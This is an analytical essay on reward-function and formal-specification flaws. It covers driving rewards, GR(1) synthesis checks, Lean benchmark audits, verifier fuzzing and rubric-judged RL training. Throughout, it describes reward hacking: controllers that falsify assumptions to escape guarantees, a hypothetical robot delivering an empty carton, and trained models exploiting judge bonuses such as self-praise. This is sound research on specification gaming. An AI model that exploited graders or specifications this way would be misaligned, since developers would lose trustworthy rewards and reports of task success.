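The task is set on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. It counts as hungry unless it has just eaten. The aim is for the agent to avoid being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants assigned one reward to each combination of hunger and thirst, chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and had an hour to train agents and revise their choices. The reward had to work wherever the food and water were.

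Sixteen of the 30, or 53 percent, submitted a reward function whose best policy was wrong for at least some layouts. One of them chose these values:

| State | Participant's reward | Reward that matches the task |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 | 0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 | 0 |
| Fed but thirsty | −0.35 | 1 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1 |

The participant had ranked the states from worst to best and given the highest reward for being neither hungry nor thirsty. But the policy that earns the most total reward is to keep drinking and never eat. Suppose the water is nine steps from the food, and the agent is lucky enough to reach the food before it gets thirsty. It earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 points on the walk there and 10 points over about ten steps of eating, then loses 9 points walking back hungry and thirsty. The trip takes 28 steps and earns roughly 3.7 points, whereas staying at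 the water for 28 steps earns 8.4.

This reward function is easy to read and has no bug, but its text doesn't show which behaviour maximises it. Booth and colleagues found that 83 percent of participants judged how good each state was in isolation, and only 30 percent mentioned how rewards accumulate. Participants in the capture-the-flag experiment may have made a similar mistake by picturing the intended behaviour, seeing that it met the specification and not looking for other behaviour that also met it.

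A four-number reward language is also extremely restricted. Its language gap was zero for this task because 0, 0, 1, 1 expresses the aim exactly. Every available algorithm could learn from those values, yet 97 percent of participants added shaping rewards. So even when a tiny language can express the right objective, the designer's error isn't guaranteed to be small. The experiment can't show whether the same people would have done better or worse with free-form Python.

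Watching trained agents did not reliably correct participants' choices either. In a study by Booth and colleagues, 22 participants tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts. Fifteen of them had tried another that performed substantially better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Yet in a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92 percent said they had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function.

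### Published driving rewards

Designers and reviewers can also miss flaws in a reward function before it is published. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars. Thirteen clearly used reward shaping, for instance to keep the car near the centre of the lane. The team examined ten of the 19 papers in detail, and nine of those gave enough information to calculate the total reward for particular drives.

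Their simplest test compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays safely parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher total reward.

A second test measured how much risk each reward function tolerates. In an invented example, a car earns 1 point per kilometre, loses 20 for a crash and gets nothing for staying parked. On a ten-kilometre journey, a safe arrival earns 10 points and a crash halfway earns 5 − 20 = −15. Driving and parking are equally good when the probability $p$ of a safe arrival satisfies

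$$10p - 15(1-p) = 0,$$

which gives $p = 0.6$. That is three safe journeys for every two crashes, or 20 kilometres per crash. Any car that averages more than 20 kilometres between crashes therefore does better by driving than by staying parked. The designer who picked a penalty of 20 may have thought it severe, and nothing in the code would suggest otherwise.

Knox and colleagues examined nine published reward functions for driving. Even the strictest scored driving above parking for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as they estimated a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 would. One of the nine came from a racing video game, and they say that one should not have to meet real-world safety standards.

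Some designers may have kept crash penalties low on purpose, because a large penalty can teach an unskilled agent never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a small penalty as a training aid and raise it to its true value as the agent improves.

These flaws do not seem to come from complicated code. For eight papers, the reward designers explained their process, and all had started with a weighted sum of a few measurements and then adjusted it by trial and error. But readers often lacked the information to check the result. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined in detail fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a drive.

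The tests worked because someone chose two concrete outcomes and asked which one earned more reward. Most people can tell that a parked car is better than a crashed one, even if they can't judge a list of weights. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses a similar idea in a metric that compares a person's preferences between sets of runs with the preferences a reward function implies. It warns that the result may mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. Such comparisons need a reward function that someone can run or calculate, and this is usually possible when the function is a general-purpose program.

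### The missing comparison

These studies undermine the claim that formality alone makes a specification readable. They do not show whether restricted languages are easier or harder to read than ordinary code, because none of them had the same people read the same flawed objective in both a restricted language and a general-purpose one.

The two studies' error rates can't be compared, even though they are similar. Participants gave wrong answers in 55 percent of the capture-the-flag cases, where they judged specifications written by other people. The 53 percent figure is the share of reward designers who submitted a faulty reward function of their own, for a different task.

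The closest evidence comes from Siu and colleagues, who had the same people read specifications as formulas, English text and decision trees. Only the notation varied, not what the specifications could express, and accuracy barely changed. But an indented English translation of a formula is still very different from a Python function. Greenman and colleagues knew of two earlier studies that compared temporal languages, but only with one another. Booth and colleagues suggest that reward machines might help people design better rewards by giving them more structure, but leave testing the idea to others.

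A direct test could use the boat race and other tasks that designers can express in both Python and reward machines. Researchers would randomly assign each reader to one notation, show them both sound and misconceived objectives, and ask which ones would lead to unwanted behaviour. They would need to count missed flaws and false alarms separately, because a notation that only made readers more suspicious would lead them to catch more flaws but also to reject more sound objectives. A second group would have to write the objectives, since people who read a language well may still write it badly.

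Even that experiment would measure only the designer's error, because it would leave out every objective that one of the notations cannot express.

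## What automatic checks find, and what they miss

People in the capture-the-flag experiment seem to have approved bad specifications because they stopped looking once they found a plan that won. A program can keep looking for a plan that loses, and when the specification is written in a restricted language, it can sometimes check every possible plan.

### Requests that never come

The formula

$$\Box(\text{request} \to \Diamond\,\text{answer})$$

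means that every request eventually gets an answer. It also holds if nobody ever makes a request, because an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. A specification is *vacuous* if a system can satisfy it without doing what its author wrote it to require.

One test for vacuity replaces the important part of a formula with something impossible. If "false" replaces "answer" in the formula above, every request must lead to an event that can't happen, so the formula holds only in runs without requests. A system that satisfies the altered formula therefore satisfies the original only because no requests occur.

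Vacuity is most dangerous when the agent controls whether the "if" part comes true. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (Ehlers and Raman, 2014) describes a delivery robot that must visit a marked region after every "move it" signal and must avoid an obstacle. The signal can arrive only if the robot has just reported that it is ready, but the first draft of the specification never requires the robot to report this. A robot that never does so gets no signals and can stay where it is without violating the specification.

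Two tests in their software hint at the missing requirement. The first checks whether any controller can still meet the specification when an output is permanently off, and one can when "ready" is off. The second counts how many steering errors the robot can tolerate. A designer would expect one, because the marked region is one cell from the obstacle, but the software reports five. When the designer adds the missing requirement, the count drops to one.

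### A controller that breaks its own assumptions

Ehlers and Raman wrote their software for *reactive synthesis*, which builds a controller automatically from a formal specification. The specification lists *assumptions* about the environment and *guarantees* about the system. The controller must ensure that if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold. Synthesis involves no training, but the controller can exploit a bad specification much as a trained agent exploits a bad reward function.

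Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, distinguish specifications that are too strict from those that are too loose. Synthesis software reports failure when no controller can meet the specification, but if the specification leaves gaps, the software fills them arbitrarily and returns a controller. In their example, an arbiter that shares a resource between two processes must eventually grant every request and never grant access to both processes at once. A controller can satisfy this specification by granting access to each process in turn forever, even if neither has asked.

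Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest tying grants to requests with a stronger formula for each process, $\Box(\text{request} \leftrightarrow \Diamond\,\text{grant})$. No controller can satisfy this formula as written. If a process makes no request at the first moment, the formula rules out all later grants, but if the process then makes a request at the second moment, the formula requires a grant. Synthesis software would report this conflict, whereas it accepts the original formula and returns a controller with no warning. Kress-Gazit and Torfah conclude that completeness has no formal definition, because it depends on what the user intends.

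A controller can also avoid having to deliver the guarantees by making an assumption false, because the guarantees apply only "if the assumptions hold". Ehlers and Raman study this in *generalised reactivity(1)*, or GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic. It allows conditions on how a run starts, conditions on each step and conditions that must recur forever. This restriction reduces synthesis time from doubly exponential in the size of the specification, as in full linear temporal logic, to exponential.

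GR(1) rules out one form of the trick, in which the controller breaks a step-by-step guarantee to force the environment to break an assumption later. But a controller can sometimes meet every step-by-step guarantee and still make an assumption fail.

Their example has two robots on a small grid. The controller steers the main robot, which has to go back and forth between two corners. The designer assumes that the other robot never moves into the main robot's current cell. To prevent a standoff, the designer also assumes that when the robots are next to each other and the main robot stays put, the other one will eventually move.

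The specification looks sound, and the software finds a controller that satisfies it from every starting position. But when the other robot is in one of three particular cells and the main robot is immediately to its right, the other robot cannot avoid getting stuck. The assumption that it will eventually move is then false, so the main robot can stay where it is forever, never patrol again, and still satisfy the specification.

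To detect this, Ehlers and Raman add an impossible guarantee, that "false" becomes true infinitely often:

$$\Box\Diamond\,\text{false}.$$

No controller can deliver this, so a controller can satisfy the specification only from positions where it can break an assumption. The software lists those positions. In the two-robot example, the designer can then change the assumption so that it also counts as met in the top row. When the analysis is repeated, it finds no position from which the controller can break the revised assumption.

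This is reward hacking inside a restricted language, where satisfying the formula is the proxy. The restriction also helps expose it. Ehlers and Raman note that GR(1)'s strict structure gives the analysis a well-defined meaning for each starting position, which general temporal-logic synthesis loses when it converts the formula. Full temporal logic still permits a cruder check of whether a controller can force the assumptions to fail from the start.

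A listed position may not be a fault. Ehlers and Raman say that a designer may intend the controller to break an assumption, for instance after an input that could not occur in the real environment. A specification can also pass the check and still be bad. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, describe a system that must grant every request but must withhold a grant immediately after a cancel signal. Since the environment could cancel forever, no controller can meet both demands. Assuming that the environment never cancels makes both achievable, and no controller can make this assumption false because the environment can always comply. But the resulting system would ignore the cancel signal.

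Ehlers and Raman chose simple examples and expect experienced designers to spot the problems in them without help. They did not measure how often the software finds faults in specifications that people use. They also say the software cannot detect when an engineer has misunderstood what the system is for.

### What the Lean audits found

Larger counts come from Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs. AI developers use collections of Lean problems to test and train theorem-proving models. A small program called the kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement matches the original problem.

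In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checkers over 13 variants of five such collections, 10,318 problems in all. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, 398 of which came with a machine-verifiable certificate that the statement was unprovable or vacuous.

They warn against reading these counts as error rates. Many variants are copies or revisions of the same collection, and two of the 13 contain identical statements. Most findings are only warnings about risky patterns. Of the 398 certified defects, 208 are in one collection, ProverBench, where the checkers found 199 unsound axioms. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so a model can "solve" a problem by citing it.

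Many warnings concern arithmetic. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0. One problem is to prove that, for positive whole numbers $a$ and $b$, every number of the form $a^2+1$ also has the form $b^2-4b+5$, and that the second set contains other numbers too. This is true in ordinary arithmetic, where the first set is 2, 5, 10 and so on, and the second is the same set plus 1. In the Lean version, $b^2-4b$ becomes 0 for every $b$ up to 4, so the second set starts at 5. The theorem is then false because 2 is in the first set but not the second.

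Contradictory hypotheses have the opposite effect, because they make a theorem trivially provable. An early version of one problem in the CombiBench collection described a sequence that repeats with period $N$ and with no smaller period. The Lean statement counted zero as a smaller period, and every sequence repeats with period zero. No sequence could satisfy these hypotheses, so any conclusion could be proved from them.

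Checkers of this kind can't detect when a formal statement is true and provable but differs from the original problem. For example, a 1983 Olympiad problem requires a proof of an inequality and the conditions for equality, but several Lean versions include only the inequality. Finding the omission requires reading the original problem, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried to automate this with language models. On 92 problems, GPT-5.2 found 91 percent of the errors, but only 24 percent of its flags were correct. The researchers chose these problems because labels were available, so the figures may not hold for a typical collection.

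A strong solver sometimes finds such a mismatch by exploiting it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount how Aristotle, a theorem-proving system, found a trivial proof for the Lean version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. That version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed until Aristotle solved it.

### Specifications for programs

A program specification is more like a reward function than a theorem is, since it describes what something should do. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI systems to audit CLEVER, a collection of 161 programming tasks with human-written reference specifications in Lean. They judged 80 of the 161 specifications arguably wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding.

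In 48 of the 80, the author made a mistake in encoding the task in Lean. The most common mistake, found in 15 tasks, was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, provided the list isn't empty. If the specification is "the list isn't empty, and the output is its largest number", no output can satisfy it when the list is empty. This is an implementation bug, because the specification differs from what its author meant. The remaining errors concerned meaning, and in 21 cases the author had misread the English description. Those are closer to misconceived objectives, since the specification may match exactly what its author had in mind.

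Earlier researchers tested the same specifications on many generated inputs and flagged only 18 of the 161. Trying to prove programs correct against the reference specifications exposed about half of the flawed ones. For most of the others, the AI systems proved a program correct against the flawed specification, more often when the flaw made the specification weaker.

CLEVER's own scoring also allows vacuous matches. It accepts a model's specification if the model proves it equivalent to the reference, meaning that exactly the same programs satisfy both. Any two specifications that no program can satisfy therefore pass. Sosso and colleagues found two such matches among their results. They also found 13 tasks whose references were sound but whose English descriptions allowed another reasonable reading. For those tasks, even a perfect comparison with the description would not settle which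 specification is right.

### A faithful translation with contradictory hypotheses

Mei and Douglas (2026) combine language-model review with mechanical checks in *Beyond LLM Judge*. They translated part of a standard reference work on mathematical functions into Lean, including a formula about the points in one quarter of the complex plane where the Fresnel integral equals zero. The source lists these points in order of distance from the origin. The Lean version instead required their real part, the horizontal coordinate, to increase at every step.

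No such list exists. There are zeros with horizontal coordinates arbitrarily close to 0, so none can come first. The hypotheses therefore contradicted one another, which made the theorem vacuous. The language-model reviewers judged it faithful, all the other methods in the comparison accepted it, and its proof compiled.

A mechanical check caught the error by replacing the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and compiling the proof again. The proof still compiled, so it did not depend on the conclusion. Vacuity checks like this one can also raise false alarms. On three other datasets, 21 of the 39 statements they flagged turned out to be sound, though two of those datasets had no finished proofs available, so the software could only look for trivial ones.

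In another case, the translation was correct but the original mathematics was wrong. According to the source, a certain error is at most $C|z|^2$ for some fixed number $C$ and every $z$ in the unit disk. For the function $e^z$, the error is exactly $|z|$, so $C$ would have to be at least 100 at $z = 0.01$, at least 1,000 at $z = 0.001$, and larger without limit as $z$ approaches 0. The language models correctly judged the translation faithful, and only a numerical check showed that the claim was false.

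This error resembles a misconceived objective, but a machine could find it because a theorem's truth doesn't depend on what anyone wants. This kind of check can't detect when a designer rewards the wrong thing, because a reward function isn't a statement that can be true or false.

The Lean evidence is more about formal notation than about restricted languages. Lean is a full programming language that can also express most of mathematics, so it lacks the guarantees that finite-state machines offer. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that its rich type system makes tools for finding counterexamples harder to build. The placeholder check needs a finished proof and finds a contradiction only if the proof uses it, whereas the GR(1) analysis covers every position in the specified game. The audits therefore show that formal notation does not prevent mistakes, but they do not show how common mistakes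 would be in a narrower language.

### Fuzzing verifiers

A verifier that grades a language model's answers is also a reward function, and usually an ordinary program. *Fuzzing* means running a program on many unusual inputs to make it fail. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, fuzzed verifiers for arithmetic answers, structured commands to other software, and short programs. He wrote verifiers with deliberate flaws, paired them with stricter versions, and generated wrong answers designed to pass.

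| Task | Wrong answers accepted by the flawed verifier | Accepted by the strict verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 83% | 0% |
| Structured commands | 87% | 0% |
| Short programs | 56% | 0% |

The strict verifiers' zeros apply only to these cases, and Ray chose both the flaws and the tricks. The table therefore shows that fuzzing can find such faults, but it doesn't show how common they are in practice.

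Ray also tested the open-source checker math-verify on 100 arithmetic answers, 60 of them wrong. It accepted ten wrong answers, all of which mentioned the right number without presenting it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the wrong answers. He presents this as a trade-off because the stricter checker accepts fewer formats, but both checkers accepted all 40 correct answers in this test. The stricter one might still reject correct answers in formats that the test did not include.

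A third program, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong commands, but only because it could not parse any of them. Its perfect score is therefore not evidence that it can detect wrong commands.

Fuzzing can find misconceptions as well as bugs, but only when someone supplies the right answers. A verifier that passes any program that succeeds on the visible tests may do exactly what its author meant. The author's mistake is then believing that passing those tests shows a program is correct. In a small trial with 16 wrong programs, a verifier that relied on visible tests and printed output accepted all of them. Hidden tests revealed the mistake because they specified the intended behavior a second time and more fully. If the author of the hidden tests had overlooked the same cases, the two verifiers would have agreed and fuzzing would have found nothing.

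### Which flaws need the designer's intention

| Flaw | Can a machine find it without knowing the intention? |
|---|---|
| Hypotheses that contradict one another | Yes, though in Lean the search may fail |
| Demands that no controller can meet | Yes, in GR(1) and linear temporal logic |
| A theorem that is false | Yes, if the search finds a counterexample |
| A controller that can break an assumption | It can find the possibility, but the designer must decide whether it is unwanted |
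| A robot that never has to report ready | It can find the possibility, but the designer must decide whether it is unwanted |
| An arbiter that grants access nobody requested | It can produce the controller, but the designer must recognise the behaviour as wrong |
| An assumption that nobody ever cancels | No |
| A question left out of a translated problem | No, it needs the original problem |
| A verifier that trusts the visible tests | No, it needs further tests or labelled answers |
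| A description with two reasonable readings | No, and the description does not settle the matter |

The lagoon circuit that a cycle search finds in the boat race shows the same kind of flaw as the robot that never reports ready. For such flaws, the software produces a plan that satisfies the specification, a task people did badly in the capture-the-flag experiment. The designer only has to recognise that the plan is bad. That ought to be easier than thinking of the plan unaided, but none of these studies measured whether designers catch more flaws this way.

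## Whether the flaw moves into the definitions of the basic terms

The checks described so far take the named events for granted and don't examine the labelling function, which decides when each one occurs. Toro Icarte and colleagues define it as a function from the agent's latest step (a state, an action and the next state) to the set of events that are true:

$$L : S \times A \times S \to 2^{\mathcal{P}}$$

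The reward from a simple reward machine in state $u$ depends only on $u$ and $L(s,a,s')$. If two runs produce the same sequence of events, every such machine gives them the same rewards and every formula is true of both or false of both, so rewriting the machine or the formula can't distinguish the runs.

The restriction on the language doesn't apply to the labelling function $L$, which may be arbitrary code or a neural network. Hahn and colleagues include $L$ in their model of the environment, alongside the states and actions, so their guarantees about an objective assume that the labels mean what the designer thinks they mean.

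### A delivery without the parcel

Suppose a designer wants a robot to carry a parcel from a van to a customer's doormat, and writes

$$\Diamond\,\text{delivered} \;\wedge\; \Box\,\neg\text{damaged}.$$

The formula requires that the parcel is eventually delivered and never damaged, and the run ends at the first delivery. The formula is right as a statement about those two events. The parcel counts as damaged if a shock sensor inside it has registered a hard knock, and as delivered when a camera classifier detects a box on the mat.

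An empty carton is lying in the hallway. The robot slides it onto the mat and leaves the parcel in the van. The classifier detects a box and the shock sensor registers nothing, so the formula is true.

The formula even favours this behaviour. If the robot has a one-in-twenty chance of dropping the parcel on the way, actually delivering the parcel satisfies the formula with probability 0.95, while using the carton satisfies it with probability 1. The condition the designer added to protect the parcel therefore makes leaving it in the van the better policy under the formula.

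A vacuity check finds nothing wrong, because the robot has to bring about a real event to satisfy the formula. A colleague who compared the formula with the English sentence would find nothing wrong either. The objective is misconceived because the classifier detects boxes, as the designer meant it to, but the designer wrongly believed that a box on the mat means a delivery. If the robot had used a cushion that the classifier mistook for a box, the fault would be closer to an implementation bug. In either case, a Python reward function that called the same classifier would have the same flaw.

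The camera creates a language gap. A parcel on the mat and a carton on the mat produce the same events, so no formula over these two events can rank the real delivery higher. The designer needs a new event, such as a scan of the parcel's tracking code.

### Reward machines with unreliable labels

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) notes that traditional methods for training agents with reward machines assume a perfect labelling function. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) calls that assumption unrealistic, because the labels come from robot sensors, which are seldom perfect.

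Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, studied what agents do when they have to estimate the labels. In one task, an agent has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it has only a rough idea of which squares contain gold. Either every dig in a square produces gold or none does, but one method treats each dig as an independent chance. If the agent gives a square without gold a 30 percent chance of holding some, five digs there raise its estimate of the probability that it has found gold to $1-0.7^5$, or 83 percent. Agents that used this method usually dug in the same square repeatedly.

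In another task, a car has to pass a traffic light that it can't see while reversing. A second method rounds every uncertain label to its more likely value. If the light is green more often than red, the method labels it green whenever the car reverses through the crossing. The car is then never recorded as passing a red light, which gives it a reason to drive backwards instead of waiting. Agents using this method failed to learn the task.

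In a third task, a robot has to make sure that the kitchen chores are done. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of needing no work, but the robot can't tell which chores need work until it enters the kitchen. The probability that someone has washed the dishes therefore stays at one in three while the robot is outside. If the robot instead treats each step outside as a new one-in-three chance, after ten steps it puts that probability at $1-(2/3)^{10}$, or 98 percent.

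These agents lost reward by misleading themselves, because their reward depended on the true labels. The delivery robot's reward depends on its faulty label instead. If the digging agent's reward had depended on its own estimate, digging repeatedly in a worthless square would presumably have been a good policy. The experiments therefore show that agents can settle on behaviour that exploits labelling errors, but don't measure reward hacking through a faulty label.

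In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024), Li and colleagues fixed the problem by training a network to predict the reward machine's state from the agent's whole history, which worked about as well as giving the agent the true state. They also tried GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, as the labeller. Both remedies help an agent that is uncertain about an event, but they would not help if the designer had defined the event wrongly.

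### Four definitions of "correct"

When developers train a language model on mathematics problems, the specification is often a single rule that rewards correct answers. "Correct" then means whatever the verifier accepts. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four common verifier configurations on correct answers rewritten in ways that keep their meaning by construction, such as adding a full stop or leaving a fraction unsimplified. Every rejection was therefore a false negative, and nobody had to judge it. She scored each configuration only on the kinds of answer it is meant to handle.

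| Configuration | Equivalent answers accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation (50%) |
| Text, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | Unsimplified fractions that it could not parse (52%) |
| math-verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation (93%) |
| math-verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (74%) |

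The last two rows use the same library with different settings, and they disagreed on 49.9 percent of the pairs they judged. A developer who changes the settings changes the objective, even if the rule "reward correct answers" stays the same.

Xin also tried wrong answers that were off by one. Three configurations rejected all of them. The second configuration in the table rejected them when the right answer was below 10,000 and accepted them when it was 10,000 or more. It allows a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepts 10,001 when the right answer is 10,000. The code does what it was written to do, but a tolerance that suits measurements is wrong for counting problems. So this flaw is probably a misconception, whereas rejecting an answer because of a full stop looks more like a bug.

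The audit didn't involve training any model, so it doesn't estimate the harm. It does show that someone can test a definition by itself, on an ordinary processor, and find exactly where it fails.

### Rubrics and their judges

Open-ended questions have no reference answer to compare with, so developers often use a *rubric*, a list of short, weighted criteria. A judge, usually another language model, marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A rubric is a very simple reward language in which the judge does the labelling.

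In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) kept the rubrics fixed and planted a flaw in the judging. They added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They tested four such features on two sets of tasks. In six of the eight combinations, the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between step 68 and step 478 of training. On a set of medical questions, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. A fault in the labelling can therefore spoil training even when the criteria stay the same. Because the researchers planted the faults, the experiment doesn't show how often real judges have ones this easy to exploit.

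In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's errors from flaws in the rubric. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and scientific questions. Half the runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and half used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models, not used in training, graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

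Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the judge had just begun to credit. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | Wrong share of new credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 92% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
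| Strong | Science | 92% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but both judges made the same kinds in similar proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it implied something it should have stated, or when it merely touched on the right topic.

To test the rubric itself, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel models compare the trained model's answers with the original model's, first with the rubric and then without it. For the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 2.9 for conciseness, 1.1 for relevance and 0.9 for factual correctness.

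The likely reason is that 90.2 percent of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6 percent went to avoiding errors and other faults. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, nine for including particular facts and one for avoiding false statements. A short, accurate answer with four of the facts scores 5 out of 10, while a long answer with seven of the facts and several falsehoods scores 7. The worse answer wins even though the judge marked every criterion correctly. In the actual run, answers nearly tripled in length.

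A better judge can't correct this, though it did help. In both subjects, overall quality fell less than half as much with the strong judge as with the weak one. The strong judge already agreed with medical experts about as well as the panel members did, so there was little room to improve that agreement.

The comparison has weaknesses. Language models judged the quality of the answers, each configuration was trained only once, and the link between the rubric's balance and the decline is a correlation. When judging without the rubric, the panel was also instructed to mark down long answers that got several things wrong. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it means the panel was applying a second specification, which explicitly included the fault neglected in the rubric.

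### Relocation or confinement

This evidence could mean that restriction only moves the flaw. The delivery formula is short and correct because the difficult part of the objective is now in the definition of "delivered", which checking the formula doesn't test. The evidence could also mean that restriction confines the flaw to a place where it is easier to find. The designer has two definitions to examine instead of a whole program, and can test the classifier on a parcel, an empty carton and a neighbour's parcel without training a robot.

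Switching to the strong judge removed most of the wrong credit without changing any rubric, which is good evidence that the flaw was mostly confined to the judge. Python programmers can get the same benefit by putting each definition in its own function, but a simple reward machine requires this separation because it can access the environment only through those definitions.

Testing definitions one at a time can miss errors, though. In the kitchen task, the label was as accurate as possible at every step, and the error arose from combining the steps. The delivery definitions also fail in combination, since "damaged" refers to the parcel while "delivered" applies to any box. Testing the existing criteria in the medical rubrics would not have revealed what the rubrics lacked. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, makes the same distinction between verifier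 errors and specification errors, and notes that a better judge fixes only verifier errors.

A definition can also pass its tests and fail later. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. A designer who tried the off-by-one answers only on small numbers would have measured an error rate of zero. The survey also describes a verifier that caught 68 percent of wrong answers from weak models but only 17 percent from stronger ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what developers observe in training, including the reward, is in general not enough to detect wrong answers that the verifier accepts, so they need separate audits of correctness.

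So confinement helps, but only partly. It works best for a flaw that lies inside one definition and that somebody can test against known answers, and it doesn't help with a term that nobody thought to define.

### Restricting the definitions too

The designer could require every event to be defined by a readable condition on measurements. "Delivered" might mean that the mat carries between 1.9 and 2.1 kilograms and that a scanner beside it has read the tracking code. A checker can analyse that condition together with the formula, and the empty carton no longer counts as delivered.

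But the formula now also excludes some genuine deliveries, such as when rain has made the parcel heavier or its code is smudged. A robot that moved the label to a two-kilogram brick would still satisfy the formula. The flaw has moved again, to the assumption that weight and a code identify a parcel.

Mathematics checkers give an idea of how many correct answers a rule-based check can miss. According to Gupta and Joshi, when rule-based checkers accept a mathematical answer, they are right at least 99 percent of the time, but they recognise only 86 to 93 percent of correct answers. On general science questions, they recognise 35 to 58 percent of correct answers.

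Nobody knows how to define some terms with a readable condition. One criterion in the medical rubrics, for example, requires that an answer contain "no medically incorrect statements", and only a judge who knows medicine can apply it. A language that allowed only simple definitions would have to drop that criterion, although the rubric study suggests that such criteria needed more weight.

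## What happens when models are trained against strict and flexible graders

Rule-based mathematics checkers reject many correct answers, but some developers still prefer them for training because they rarely accept wrong ones.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* trains a language model on questions whose answers a verifier can check. The model writes several answers to each question, the verifier gives each one a reward, usually 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), gives each answer a push that depends on its reward $r_i$, the mean reward $m$ of the whole group and the standard deviation $s$ of the group's rewards:

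$$\text{push}_i=\frac{r_i-m}{s}$$

If the verifier accepts four of the model's 16 answers, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted answer gets a push of +1.73 and each rejected answer a push of −0.58. If the verifier accepts all 16 or none, every push is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts gets the same push as a right one.

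The Chinese developer DeepSeek used this method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A rule compared the model's final answers to mathematics problems with the known answers, and a compiler ran its code on test cases. Another rule rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the required tags. With these rules alone, the model's accuracy on a competition mathematics exam rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. DeepSeek decided against neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models hack them during large-scale training and because retraining them is expensive.

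DeepSeek used neural reward models for general requests, where no rule could measure helpfulness. But it added them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because it found that training with them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, gives another reason to prefer rules: when the reward is a known computation, developers can reason about what it pushes the model towards. This resembles the argument for restricted languages. According to Gupta and Joshi, an earlier review by Srivastava and Aggarwal makes the stronger claim that verifiable rewards effectively eliminate reward hacking, since a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

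### How close this comes to a test of reward languages

Comparing rule-based verifiers with model graders is the nearest available test of the question, but it does not directly test reward languages. A rule-based verifier is normally written in a general-purpose language, so its strictness comes from what its author chose to check rather than from limits on the language. The experiments also start from existing graders or from flaws that researchers planted, so they can show what a flawed grader does to training but not how often designers would produce one in each language.

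The comparison is still informative because strict and flexible graders fail in ways that resemble the two distances. A strict rule rejects correct answers in forms its author didn't provide for, much as a restricted language can't express some objectives. A flexible grader accepts more forms, but it may also accept answers that nobody meant it to accept. Training against both shows which kind of error a model exploits.

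Even a rule that compares final answers perfectly will reward solutions that reach the correct answer through unsound reasoning. Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2025) report many such solutions in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. These are false positives if the developer wants sound reasoning.

### Rules against model graders in mathematics

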